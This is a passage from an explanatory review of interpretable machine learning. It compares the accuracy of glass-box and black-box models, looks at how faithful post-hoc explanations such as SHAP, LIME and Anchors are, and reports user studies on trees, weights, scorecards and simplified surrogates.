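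More recent comparisons mostly use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we pick at random one person who repaid a loan and one who didn't, the AUC is the probability that the model gives the better score to the one who repaid. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly has an AUC of 1.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) found a small advantage for black boxes. Across eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, four kinds of black box had an average AUC of 0.917. An additive model, which adds up one curve per feature like the bike-rental model, reached 0.900, and a linear model reached 0.883. The black boxes therefore ranked about 17 more pairs per 1,000 correctly than the additive model did.

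A stronger additive model can close the accuracy gap. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model that can also include effects of pairs of features, had the highest average AUC, at 0.9188. The best black box, LightGBM, averaged 0.9174, though it was slightly ahead on the 24 real-world datasets. The paper's own compact models had 14 to 28 times fewer parts to explain than the strongest methods, and their AUC was 0.006 to 0.014 lower. In this comparison, accuracy fell when models were made compact, not merely when they were made readable.

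Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, give the clearest evidence of a tie. They used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to predict who had ever had a heart attack. The explainable boosting machine scored an AUC of 0.8430, and the best black box, a large pretrained neural network for tables, scored 0.8440. The team had decided before testing that a difference of less than 0.005 would be too small to matter, and it showed that any disadvantage was smaller than that. This is stronger evidence of equality than merely failing to find a difference.

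The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Two of the survey's 39 features recorded an earlier heart diagnosis and a chest scan. Both may be consequences of heart disease, so they may reveal the outcome the models were predicting. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, while the ten models differed from one another by less than 0.005.

Black boxes still predict better in some cases. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) predicted which applicants to Danish colleges would complete their degrees. A transformer, a neural network that reads each student's grades as a sequence, reached an AUC of 0.696, compared with 0.685 for logistic regression. Ranking applicants by average grade and study program gave at most 0.646, so logistic regression provided most of the improvement.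 A college would have to decide whether a further gain of 0.011 justifies using a model that applicants and officials can't check.

These results support Rudin's claim about accuracy for many tabular datasets, but they don't show that the accurate glass-box models are easy to understand. The heart model used 37 features after the two removals, and some of its effects depended on two features at once. People in the apartment study struggled with eight weights. None of these accuracy comparisons tested whether people could predict what an additive model would do.

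### Whether an approximate explanation is good enough

If a black box is more accurate, another option is to keep it and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin objects that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases are wrong. Anyone looking for a fault also has to check two models instead of one. Some explanations leave out too much to be useful. Rudin gives the example of an image model whose "evidence" that a dog is a husky highlights almost the same parts of the picture as its "evidence" that the dog is a flute.

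Selbæk and Hammer tried to measure how much an explanation leaves out. They turned SHAP's results into one curve per feature and added up the curves to make new predictions. This rebuilt model had an AUC of 0.895, close to the 0.900 of the additive model they fitted directly to the data. They conclude that an accurate black box with explanations loses little of what a readable model would show, which is somewhat at odds with Rudin's position.

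But their figures also support Rudin's objection. Across their 13 real datasets, the rebuilt model accounted for only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, compared with 54% for a similar procedure using LIME. An explanation can therefore predict outcomes nearly as well as the black box and still misstate the black box's output in many individual cases. In addition, a computer rebuilt the models, and the paper acknowledges that an explanation that uses forty features could score well and be useless to a person.

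*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation doesn't have to reproduce a model's reasoning to be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and patients rely on doctors whose explanations may not match how they reached a diagnosis. The paper cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray. The highlights made the doctors more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In an experiment by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a change in the input would affect the output.

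Hatherley and colleagues describe several experiments that also support the critics. Jesus and colleagues found that explanations sometimes made teams of people and AI perform worse. Eiband and colleagues found that explanations that gave no real reason could produce as much reported trust as genuine ones. The second result is a reason for caution about the ratings collected by Herm and colleagues. In a follow-up with 98 people, they added explanations to the neural network for brain scans, and the median rating rose from 2 to as high as 6. They didn't test whether the explanations were correct or improved anyone's decisions.

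Much of this disagreement is about what the explanation is for. A radiologist can look at a highlighted spot and judge whether it is a lesion, so the highlight can help even if it reveals little about how the model works. Someone refused a loan usually can't check the explanation this way. If the bank gives a reason that its model didn't use, the applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong problem. The risk is greater when someone designed the explanation to deceive.

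The school and housing study directly tests SHAP on tabular data, because Bell and colleagues showed the same forest with and without it. People who saw SHAP were better at anticipating the forest's output in housing but worse in education. By a rough calculation, these differences are about five and three standard errors, respectively, so neither looks like chance. Bell and colleagues suggest that SHAP helps most when the features that matter for one case differ from those that matter overall. But they used only four different cases in each domain, so the contrast may depend on which students and houses they picked.

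## Rules against weights: when each form is easier to use

The SHAP charts in the school and housing study explained one prediction at a time. A designer can instead fit one surrogate to a black box and show it to people for every case. The two most common forms are a decision tree and a list of weights. Rawshan and colleagues tested which one better helps people predict the black box's output.

The study's black box was a small neural network, trained once to judge the quality of wines and once to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. It used at most six features and classified 85% of wines and 78% of mushrooms correctly. Participants couldn't see how the network worked. They saw a decision tree or a list of weights that imitated it, and had to predict the network's answer, not the imitation's. The study therefore compares two readable forms, and can't show whether a glass box is easier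 to understand than a hidden model.

Each surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of the test cases, so someone who applied either one perfectly would score 90%. The two answers appeared on screen as "Type 1" and "Type 2", which made it harder for people to use what they already knew about wine or mushrooms.

### Using weights on a wine

The team first asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud as they worked, and sorted what the students did into seven strategies. This stage has no accuracy figures because the experimenters gave the students some guidance.

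Suppose the surrogate for wine is the following formula (the weights are invented), and a positive score means Type 2:

score = 2 × alcohol − 10 × acetic acid + 8 × sulphates − 21.

A wine has 11% alcohol, 0.4 grams of acetic acid per litre and 0.6 grams of sulphates. Its score is 22 − 4 + 4.8 − 21 = 1.8, so the answer is Type 2.

Students who did this sum usually took shortcuts, such as rounding the products and ignoring the small ones. Rawshan and colleagues call this approximate calculation. It works well unless the total is close to zero, and one student said such cases were hard to decide because the exact math was too complicated.

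Other students used a strategy the team calls feature attribution, which involves no multiplication. A bar beside each value on the screen showed whether it was high or low, and these students remembered little more than which type each feature favoured. Here the alcohol bar is fairly long, which favours Type 2, and the acetic acid bar is short, which gives little support to Type 1. The students adjusted how important they thought each feature was as they learned the network's answers.

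Students can also work backward with either strategy to find a change that would alter the answer. In the calculation, the score has to fall by just over 1.8 and each percentage point of alcohol adds 2, so lowering the alcohol to just under 10.1% is enough. One student working on a mushroom divided the 290 points needed by a weight of 90 for height and got "3 point something". Students who went by impression picked a feature that had seemed important and changed it until they thought the answer would flip. They could do this without seeing the weights, but nobody managed the division from memory.

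### Using a tree on a mushroom

Now suppose the surrogate for mushrooms is this tree, again with invented numbers. If the stem is more than 10 mm wide, the mushroom is Type 2 when it is taller than 6 cm and Type 1 otherwise. If the stem is narrower, the mushroom is Type 1 when it bruises and Type 2 otherwise.

Following a decision tree requires no calculation. Given a mushroom that is 8 cm tall, has a stem 14 mm wide and doesn't bruise, a person checks the width, takes the branch for wide stems, checks the height and answers Type 2. But doing this from memory requires recalling the right feature and threshold at each step, and students mixed these up. One compared a wine with a threshold of 0.56 when the correct one was 0.72.

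Students usually tried to change the answer by altering the feature in either the last test or the first. Lowering this mushroom's height to just under 6 cm makes it Type 1. Narrowing the stem to under 10 mm only moves it to the other branch, where it is still Type 2 because it doesn't bruise. The team treats these two approaches as versions of one strategy.

The remaining strategy students used with both forms was to repeat an earlier change, such as raising the alcohol. This takes almost no effort, but a change that works for one wine may have no effect on the next.

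### Each form won in only some conditions

The main study had 340 participants from Prolific. The team excluded another 300 people who failed questions about the tutorial, so the results apply to people who could follow the instructions. Participants saw trees, weights or a random mixture of the two. They did 40 forward simulations, half with the explanation on the screen and half from memory, and learned the network's answer after each one. Then they did 40 counterfactual tasks without feedback. (The paper gives a total of 27,600 trials, although 340 people doing 80 each would make 27,200.)

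These are the forward simulation scores:

| | Tree visible | Tree from memory | Weights visible | Weights from memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% | – | 72.3% |
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% | – |

The two missing scores appear only in a chart, but neither differed significantly from the other weights score in its row.

On the wine data, weights had a significant advantage over the tree only when people worked from memory. When the tree was visible, people using it scored 74.8%, and Rawshan and colleagues report no significant difference between them and people who could see the weights. On the mushroom data, the tree had a significant advantage only when it was visible. These scores support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that weights suited the wine data and trees suited the mushroom data.

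The team attributes the difference between the datasets to the wine data's more linear relationships and to the mushroom tree having two fewer end points than the wine tree. Anyone who did the sums exactly would have scored equally well on wine and mushrooms, because both surrogates agreed with the network on 90% of cases. Non-linearity would matter more to people who go by impressions, since "wide mushrooms are usually Type 1" is a poor guide if the effect of width depends on the other features. Two datasets are too few to separate the effect of non-linearity from that of tree size or the difficulty of the arithmetic.

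The study shows more clearly that people found trees hard to remember. Accuracy fell by 11 points on wine and 15 on mushrooms when the tree disappeared from the screen. It didn't fall significantly when the weights disappeared, and the team infers that people absorb weights more easily. But people may have made little use of the weights even when they could see them, and learned mainly from the feedback. No group received feedback without an explanation, so the study can't rule this out or show how much either form helped compared with no explanation.

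The wine tutorial for weights may have given them an extra advantage. It included a tip that high acetic acid usually means Type 1 unless alcohol or sulphates are also high, which is much easier to remember than a formula. The tutorial for trees had no such tip.

The team also varied sparsity, giving some people three non-zero weights or a tree two levels deep, and others six weights or three levels. This made no significant difference, so they left it out of the rest of the analysis. In the apartment study, people simulated a model with two visible weights much better than one with eight. But they had to name a price, whereas people in this study only had to answer yes or no and could often ignore the smaller weights. The paper doesn't report how large the effect of sparsity might have been, so there could still be a modest benefit.

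### Counterfactual tasks exposed the surrogates' errors

In the counterfactual task, people had to flip the network's answer by changing one feature as little as possible. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees (p < 0.001). On mushrooms, the difference was not significant.

Rawshan and colleagues attribute the low scores on the counterfactual tasks to the difficulty of reasoning backwards. That is probably part of the explanation, but the scores aren't directly comparable with those for forward simulation, where guessing gets half the answers right. People also did the counterfactual tasks last, when they may have been tired.

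The surrogates could also mislead people who read them correctly. Someone who reads a tree correctly and makes the smallest possible change will stop just past one of its thresholds, where the tree and the network are most likely to disagree because the network's own boundary may be a little further on. In the team's simulations of people using the wine tree, moving a feature across a threshold flipped the tree's answer 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. So some of the poor results with the wine tree probably came from people following it correctly. Simulated people who made larger changes succeeded more often, but real participants given trees tended to make small ones.

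### A simulated person

The simulations come from CoXAM, a program built to explain why people did better with one form than the other. It imitates a person who remembers parts of an explanation, picks a strategy and sometimes makes mistakes.

Its memory consists of small facts, each with an activation that rises with use and fades with time:

activation = ln(Σ 1/√t) − mismatches + random noise.

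The sum covers every past use of the fact, t is the time since each use, and mismatches measure how far the fact differs from what the person is trying to recall. With t in seconds, a fact used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1) = −2.3 before noise is added. If the person also used it 25 seconds ago, this rises to ln(0.1 + 0.2) = −1.2. The person recalls the fact only if its activation is above their personal threshold.

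CoXAM stores each weight as one fact. For a tree, it stores the feature, threshold and branches at each test as separate facts, plus the answer at the end of each path. Following a path with two tests from memory takes seven successful recalls. If each recall succeeded 90% of the time, all seven would succeed only 48% of the time. Someone who forgets one of three weights can still use the other two. This is a plausible account of why trees are harder to remember, but it isn't independent evidence, because CoXAM's designers chose to store trees that way.

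For forward simulation, the program then calculates how clear the evidence is. With weights, it divides the absolute value of the total by the sum of the absolute values of the contributions. Contributions of 5 and 4 give 9/9 = 1, while 5 and −4 give 1/9. Clearer evidence leads to faster and more accurate answers.

To choose a strategy, CoXAM weighs accuracy against time:

value = probability of being right − γ × expected time.

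Here γ is how much accuracy a person would give up to save one second. In the simulations with wine explanations visible, feature attribution was right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds, while following the tree was right 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds. Feature attribution was 3.4 percentage points more accurate but 2.5 seconds slower, so the tree is better for anyone who would give up more than about 1.4 points to save a second. The program mostly used the tree when it could use both forms, which is consistent with this. The times are rough, because the team assumed one second for each item read and two for each calculation.

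A small neural network makes the choice. The team trained it by trial and error on four other datasets so that it would start with a rough estimate of how well each strategy works.

### How well the simulation matches people

Rawshan and colleagues fitted three numbers to each participant's forward simulations: the recall threshold, the cost of time and the amount of noise in their decisions. Across twelve combinations of dataset, explanation and visibility, the fitted program's average accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. But the team had fitted the program to these same people's answers, so the results don't show how well it would predict new people.

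CoXAM was much less successful at matching individual answers. The team scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a program gives higher probability to the answers a person chose. CoXAM scored between 18.9 and 21.5, and the simpler programs scored between 21.7 and 37.0. Guessing at random, with 50% probability for each of the 40 answers, would score 40 × ln 2 = 27.7. That is better than 8 of the simpler programs' 14 scores, so they were not very difficult to beat. CoXAM's scores mean that it typically gave a probability of about 60% to the answer the person chose.

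For people with the mushroom tree, a simpler program that gave the tree's answer with occasional random mistakes did better once the team penalized extra parameters. These people may mostly have been following the tree, in which case a theory of how they chose strategies adds little.

CoXAM matched people less well on the counterfactual tasks, with a correlation of 0.72 and a typical error of 5.5 points. The team reports that CoXAM was better than a program that picks features by their overall importance at predicting which feature people would change. But the published scores seem to leave out the penalty for CoXAM's three fitted numbers. Including it would, by a rough calculation, put the simpler program ahead in four of the six groups.

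These weaknesses matter because the main study inferred people's strategies from the program instead of observing them. CoXAM implies that people with trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of counterfactual tasks, but nobody asked them whether they did. It also implies that approximate calculation was right only 48% of the time on the wine data, no better than guessing, even though the exact sum would be right 90% of the time. Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the larger numbers in the wine data, which make mental arithmetic harder. That is a little surprising, since one student in the first study remembered a weight of minus 500 from the mushroom data. The team recommends using CoXAM to form hypotheses and then testing them on real people.

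### The earlier dispute over LIME and Anchors

Earlier comparisons of rules and weights also had conflicting results. People working through models by hand did better with trees than with logistic regression, but two experiments on post-hoc explanations seemed to contradict each other.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, later proposed a method based on rules in *Anchors* (2018). They define an anchor as a set of conditions under which a model's answer stays the same at least 95% of the time when the other features vary. For a model that predicts income, one anchor is that a person has never married and has no capital gains or losses; the model then predicts that they earn at most $50,000.

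In one study, 26 students saw one or two explanations of models of income and rearrest, then predicted the models' outputs. They were asked to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Precision is the share of confident answers that were right.

| Task | LIME: answered | LIME: precision | Anchors: answered | Anchors: precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, one explanation | 89% | 68% | 43% | 100% |
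| Income, two explanations | 79% | 90% | 62% | 87% |
| Rearrest, one explanation | 55% | 98% | 25% | 98% |
| Rearrest, two explanations | 63% | 73% | 45% | 96% |

People's predictions usually had equal or higher precision with Anchors than with LIME. They were also faster with Anchors, taking 10 to 19 seconds per prediction compared with 24 to 38, but they answered fewer questions. If they had guessed at random instead of saying "I don't know", they would have been right more often with LIME in two of the four comparisons and with Anchors in the other two.

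Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required people to answer every question. They tested students who had taken a computer science or statistics course, using the same kind of income data. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples and predicted the network's answers for new people. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again, so each student served as their own comparison. The network got half the test cases wrong, so knowing the true answer didn't help students predict the network's answer.

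Accuracy on this data without explanations averaged 70.7% across forward and counterfactual tasks. LIME raised it by about 11 points (p = 0.014) and Anchors by 5 (p = 0.23). This is reasonable evidence that LIME helped, but not that it helped more than Anchors, because each estimate is uncertain by almost 9 points either way. Neither method clearly helped with counterfactual tasks when Hase and Bansal combined the income data with a set of movie reviews.

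*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) found the same ranking with a computer program in place of the students. After 16 training examples, the program predicted 94% of answers correctly with LIME, 89% with Anchors and 82% with no explanation. A computer has no trouble with arithmetic, so LIME's lead in this experiment can't come from being easier to read. LIME may just contain more information about the answer. The program saw an explanation of the case it had to predict, which Hase and Bansal had avoided because LIME can reveal the answer.

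Much of the disagreement between the two human experiments comes from how they were scored. An anchor includes the conditions under which it applies, so it suits a user who can pass difficult cases to someone else. LIME's weights include no such conditions, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that people may apply them to cases they don't fit. However, someone who must answer every time can at least base an answer on them. The tree and weights in the wine and mushroom study covered every case, so neither had this problem.

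Anchors also become unwieldy for borderline cases. For one man whose predicted chance of earning over $50,000 was 57%, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race, job and country. Almost any change would have changed the prediction, so the rule had to specify nearly everything about him. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases, though people might still apply its weights too widely.

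## Simplified versions of a model: what is gained and what is lost

The trees and weights in the wine and mushroom study were short enough to read partly because they didn't capture everything the networks did. Any short account of a long model may be easier to read because it expresses the same thing more clearly, or because it omits or misstates part of what the model does.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed two terms from logic to separate these faults. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes the whole system ("the whole truth"). The invented bank, for example, subtracts twice an applicant's debt from their income. "Debt counts against you" is a sound but incomplete explanation of its decisions. "We refuse anyone who owes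 more than $25,000" is unsound, because an applicant who earns $70,000 and owes $30,000 gets the loan. By this definition a surrogate is unsound, because its reasons come from a simpler model than the one that made the decision.

Kulesza and colleagues tested explanations with different combinations of soundness and completeness on 17 people using a music recommender. The recommender found 15 listeners with similar tastes to pick artists, then used the votes of 100 decision trees to pick songs. Some participants saw a sample of the real trees, while others saw a single simplified tree, which had only one test in the least sound version. The more complete versions showed more of the similar listeners and an overview of the whole process.

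Participants with the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the four highest scores for understanding the system. Those with sound but incomplete explanations got some of the lowest. People who saw the one-test tree understood the choice of artists well but gave the three lowest ratings of trust, and one of them couldn't see why the system kept relying on loudness. With four or five people in each group, these results are only suggestive. Participants also couldn't tell whether an explanation was unsound or incomplete. Their ratings of soundness and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, even when the explanation was high in one and low in the other.

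### Turning an equation into a scorecard or a sentence

*How Simple Can It Get?*, the study behind the seven-feature loan scorecard, measures what each simplification loses. The original loan model is a glass box that raises each of 42 features to a power and multiplies the results. The researchers first drop the features with the smallest exponents, as long as the equation still predicts nearly as well. They then simplify the pruned equation in different ways.

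Their worked example has three features left after pruning:

z = c × utilization^1.4 × months employed^−0.9 × age^−0.4.

Utilization is the share of their available credit that a person is using, c is a positive constant, and a higher z means a higher risk of default. To make a scorecard, the researchers replace each value with a yes-or-no condition, using the median as the cut-off. The sign of the exponent determines which side of the median is risky. The largest exponent gets five points and the others get points in proportion, rounded to whole numbers but never below one:

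| Feature | Exponent | Risky when | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilization | 1.4 | High | 5 |
| Months employed | −0.9 | Low | 5 × 0.9/1.4 = 3.2, rounded to 3 |
| Age | −0.4 | Low | 5 × 0.4/1.4 = 1.4, rounded to 1 |

An older applicant with high utilization and a short time in work scores 5 + 3 = 8, above the threshold of 6, so the scorecard flags them. A tally instead gives every condition one point.

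The directional rule is a separate simplification of the pruned equation. It keeps the exact values but replaces every exponent with 1 or −1, which here gives utilization / (months employed × age). The rule predicts default when utilization is high and both months employed and age are low.

Dropping the exponents can change which applicant is rated riskier. The study rescales features to run from about 0 to 10. Suppose one applicant has values of 8, 2 and 4 on the three features and another has 2, 1 and 1. With c = 1, the equation gives the first applicant 5.7 and the second 2.6. The directional rule gives them 1 and 2, which reverses the order.

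### What the simpler forms lose

The researchers tested each form as the model that makes the decisions. If a bank uses the scorecard to decide, the scorecard accurately explains the bank's decisions, but simplifying has made the predictions worse. If the bank decides with the 42-feature equation and only shows people the scorecard, its predictions stay as good as before, but the scorecard no longer accurately explains its decisions.

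They measured predictive performance by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged borrowers who default, and recall is the share of defaulters that the model flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, and the curve plots one against the other across all thresholds. A perfect model scores 1. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a model that guesses at random gets a score equal to the share of positive cases, so the baseline is different for each dataset.

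Many researchers prefer PR-AUC to ordinary AUC when the outcome is rare. PR-AUC is one of several reasonable measures, but *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that it isn't generally better than AUC and can favour improvements for groups in which the outcome is more common.

| Task | Random guessing | Full equation | Pruned equation | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
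| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Credit-card default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Pruning barely worsened predictions, even though it cut the loan model shown to people from 42 features to seven. So a model can sometimes be made much sparser without predicting noticeably worse. The directional rule predicted poorly on loans but about as well as the full equation on credit-card default. Turning values into yes-or-no conditions worsened predictions by far the most.

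These figures don't show that scorecards in general predict badly, because the researchers fixed every cut-off at the median to isolate the effect of losing the exact values. A bank designing a scorecard would choose its cut-offs more carefully. A median splits cases in half, which is a poor way to find card fraud when only about one transaction in 600 is fraudulent. The card-fraud features are also anonymised mixtures of the original measurements, so a condition like "high" means little for them.

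A simplified model can also predict as well as the original while making different decisions. The study measures this with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of people that two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On credit-card default, the directional rule matched the full equation's PR-AUC, but its tau was 0.744, which means that, ignoring ties, the two models ranked a different person as riskier in about 13% of pairs. Even pruning the loan model reversed about 8% of pairs, though PR-AUC fell by only 0.001.

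A lender can often estimate this disagreement before trying the directional rule, using the formula

tau = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two scores, which follows from the exponents and the training data. For credit-card default, ρ averaged 0.911, giving a tau of about 0.73. The estimates were off by only 0.017 on average across three of the datasets. They were off by 0.236 on account fraud, where the main features are small counts that give many people tied scores.

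### Ease, comprehension and preference

The researchers also showed 36 people the pruned equation, directional rule, scorecard and tally for loans and account fraud, without telling them how well each one predicted. Comprehension was high for all four, with 92% to 100% of answers correctly identifying how a given condition affected the prediction. Participants rated all three simplified rules easier to understand than the equation.

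When asked which form they would use in practice, people with different jobs disagreed:

| Preferred form | Finance and risk professionals (14 people) | AI researchers (20 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% |

(The percentages are shares of assessments, since people chose once for each dataset. Three of the finance professionals also did AI research, and the table leaves out two people with neither background.)

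The groups are small, but by a rough calculation the gap between them in support for the directional rule is about 2.5 standard errors, even if each person's two choices are counted as one. The AI researchers' 72% preference is less striking than it seems, because two of the four options were point-based and random choices would have given those options half the votes. The finance professionals' preference for the sentence is a little surprising, since finance already uses scorecards. Perhaps a sentence is closer to what they would tell a customer, but the study doesn't report their reasons.

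Combining these answers into one interpretability score would have hidden most of the findings. The equation did about as well as the other forms on comprehension, but people found it harder and few wanted to use it. Preferences depended on who was answering. The AI researchers mostly chose the forms that predicted worst on both datasets, though they had no way of knowing this.

The comprehension questions were also fairly easy. To know whether a low last payment raises the predicted risk, someone only has to read the word "low" or notice a minus sign. Working out a prediction is harder, and the directional sentence doesn't give enough information to do it. The loan version lists seven conditions without defining "high" or specifying what happens when only five of them hold. The classifier that scored 0.642 uses exact values and a threshold, so people were rating an incomplete description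 of it, and the omissions may have made the sentence easier. The scorecard also omits the cut-offs, but it shows how to combine the conditions.

### Making an explanation less correct in steps

None of this shows how much soundness an explanation can lose before people stop understanding the model. Baer and colleagues tested this in an experiment with time-series plots. They used wavy lines instead of images so that people couldn't rely on prior knowledge or visual intuition, and they simulated the AI so that they could set exactly how wrong each explanation was.

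Each line had a peak or a valley added at a random place, covering 15% of its length. The simulated AI answered "Class A" for a peak and "Class B" for a valley. The rest of the line had natural bumps of similar size, so people needed the highlighting to know where to look. For one group, the highlighting was in the right place. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the part the AI had used. Each of the 200 participants saw only one level of overlap.

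| Correctness of the highlighting | People | Average accuracy in predicting the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People did significantly worse when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the true difference could be anywhere from a drop of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. The researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more when correctness fell from 70% to 55%.

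Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors hardly matter. But people at 70% were already only 4 points above guessing, so they had almost no room to get worse. The results fit a steady decline to the level of guessing about as well as they fit a threshold.

Fully correct highlighting didn't guarantee success either. Of the 51 people who saw it, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly, but many others scored close to chance. When the highlighting was only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Even fully correct highlighting may not have been enough for many people because it is incomplete in Kulesza's sense. It showed which areas the AI used, but people had to discover for themselves that peaks and valleys were what mattered.

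Of the 23 participants who predicted the AI accurately, 12 described the right pattern afterwards, 9 described a wrong one and 2 described none. Some may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. Hardly anyone in the 70% and 55% groups could predict the AI, yet 40% of the first group and 37% of the second agreed that they understood how it worked.

### Showing a sparse surrogate in place of the model

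Shifted highlighting is an artificial error, and a sparse surrogate for tabular data will go wrong in other ways. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) tested such a surrogate in *Incremental XAI*. They trained a random forest to predict house prices in King County from four features, then asked 160 people to predict the forest's output using linear formulas. One group had the same formula for every house. The other groups had more detailed explanations, such as separate formulas for small and large houses, or a new LIME formula for each house.

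The single formula was among the fastest to use but led to the worst predictions. With the explanation on the screen, people given the formula misjudged the forest's predicted price by $145,000 on average, compared with $66,000 for the other groups. When people worked from memory, the errors were $270,000 and $173,000, respectively. Yet the groups didn't differ significantly in how helpful they found their explanations.

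The formula's errors can explain only part of this. Its estimates differed from the forest's predictions by $68,000 on average, or by about $81,000 in a sample with as many large houses as the one people saw. The screen displayed the formula's estimate, so people could have cut their error almost in half by copying it. They may have learned from the feedback that the estimate was unreliable and then corrected it badly.

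*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) found a similar trade-off with a different kind of question, which asked people how much a predicted house price would change if one feature changed. A sparse linear explanation was quicker to read than a full set of curves but led to the least accurate answers. The format may partly explain this, because people shown the linear explanation had to multiply by a weight, while people shown curves could read off the change.

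High overall fidelity, meaning agreement with the original model, does not guarantee that a surrogate is good enough. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that linear surrogates could closely match a neural network's outputs and still miss the network's improvements over a simple model. In several cases, the surrogate predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Such a surrogate could lead users to believe that the network is simple while hiding the reason for using one, even if no one intended to mislead them.

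One alternative is to show a little more detail. The best version in the house-price study starts with one formula for ordinary houses and lists adjustments for large ones. For example, each extra 1,000 square feet of living area adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house, and the adjustment adds another $120,000 for a house of 2,500 square feet or more. People used this version about as quickly as the single formula and predicted the forest's output much better. All of them had passed a screening test that 336 others failed, so this version may not work as well for people who struggle with formulas.

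Designers can also use the simple model to make the predictions, as Rudin recommends. When Bo and colleagues trained the single formula on real sale prices, its predictions were off by $145,000 on average, compared with $133,000 for the forest. Replacing the forest would have increased the average error by about $12,000. Keeping the forest and explaining it with the single formula would have avoided that increase, but the explanation would have misstated the forest's prediction by $68,000 on average.

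## Choosing models and making decisions: crowd workers, data scientists and professionals

Someone choosing between a forest of decision trees and a formula has to judge which will predict better on new cases. Being able to simulate both isn't enough, because a person can perfectly simulate a model that predicts badly. Researchers have therefore also tested whether readable displays help people choose a model, find its faults or use its predictions to make better decisions.

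### Picking the more accurate of two models

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk to compare models that predict the nightly price of Airbnb listings. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a real listing, two models' predictions and errors, and a bar chart of each model's most important features. They had to pick the model that would be more accurate on new listings. The instructions warned that this wouldn't always be the one with the smaller error on the listing shown.

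The team had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. It tested both on New York listings, where the New York model was more accurate. The instructions didn't mention the cities and told people to use their intuition about what affects prices.

Each person saw one of four kinds of chart. Two showed the weights of linear models, one fitted with ridge regression, which shrinks the weights, and the other with lasso, which sets some of them to exactly zero. These models were therefore black boxes only in that people didn't see the full formula. The third chart showed SHAP scores for a separate model, and the fourth was a placebo with random scores.

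The data also came in two versions. The "dense" version had 19 numerical features. The "sparse" version had eight more, including six categorical features, such as room type, that become columns of mostly zeros when encoded. "Sparse" here therefore describes the data, and the models trained on this version had more features.

| Chart | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data |
| --- | --- | --- |
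| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random scores contain no information, so 60% is surprisingly high. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people just picked the model with the smaller error on the listing shown. That strategy gives the right answer for six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones.

People may have done well with the SHAP charts on sparse data because one of the two models was so much worse. The models' test scores were 0.648 and 0.286, the widest gap in the study. On dense data, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, which left almost no difference to detect. But the gap in scores can't explain every result, because people chose correctly less than half the time between the ridge models on sparse data, whose scores differed clearly (0.606 and 0.463).

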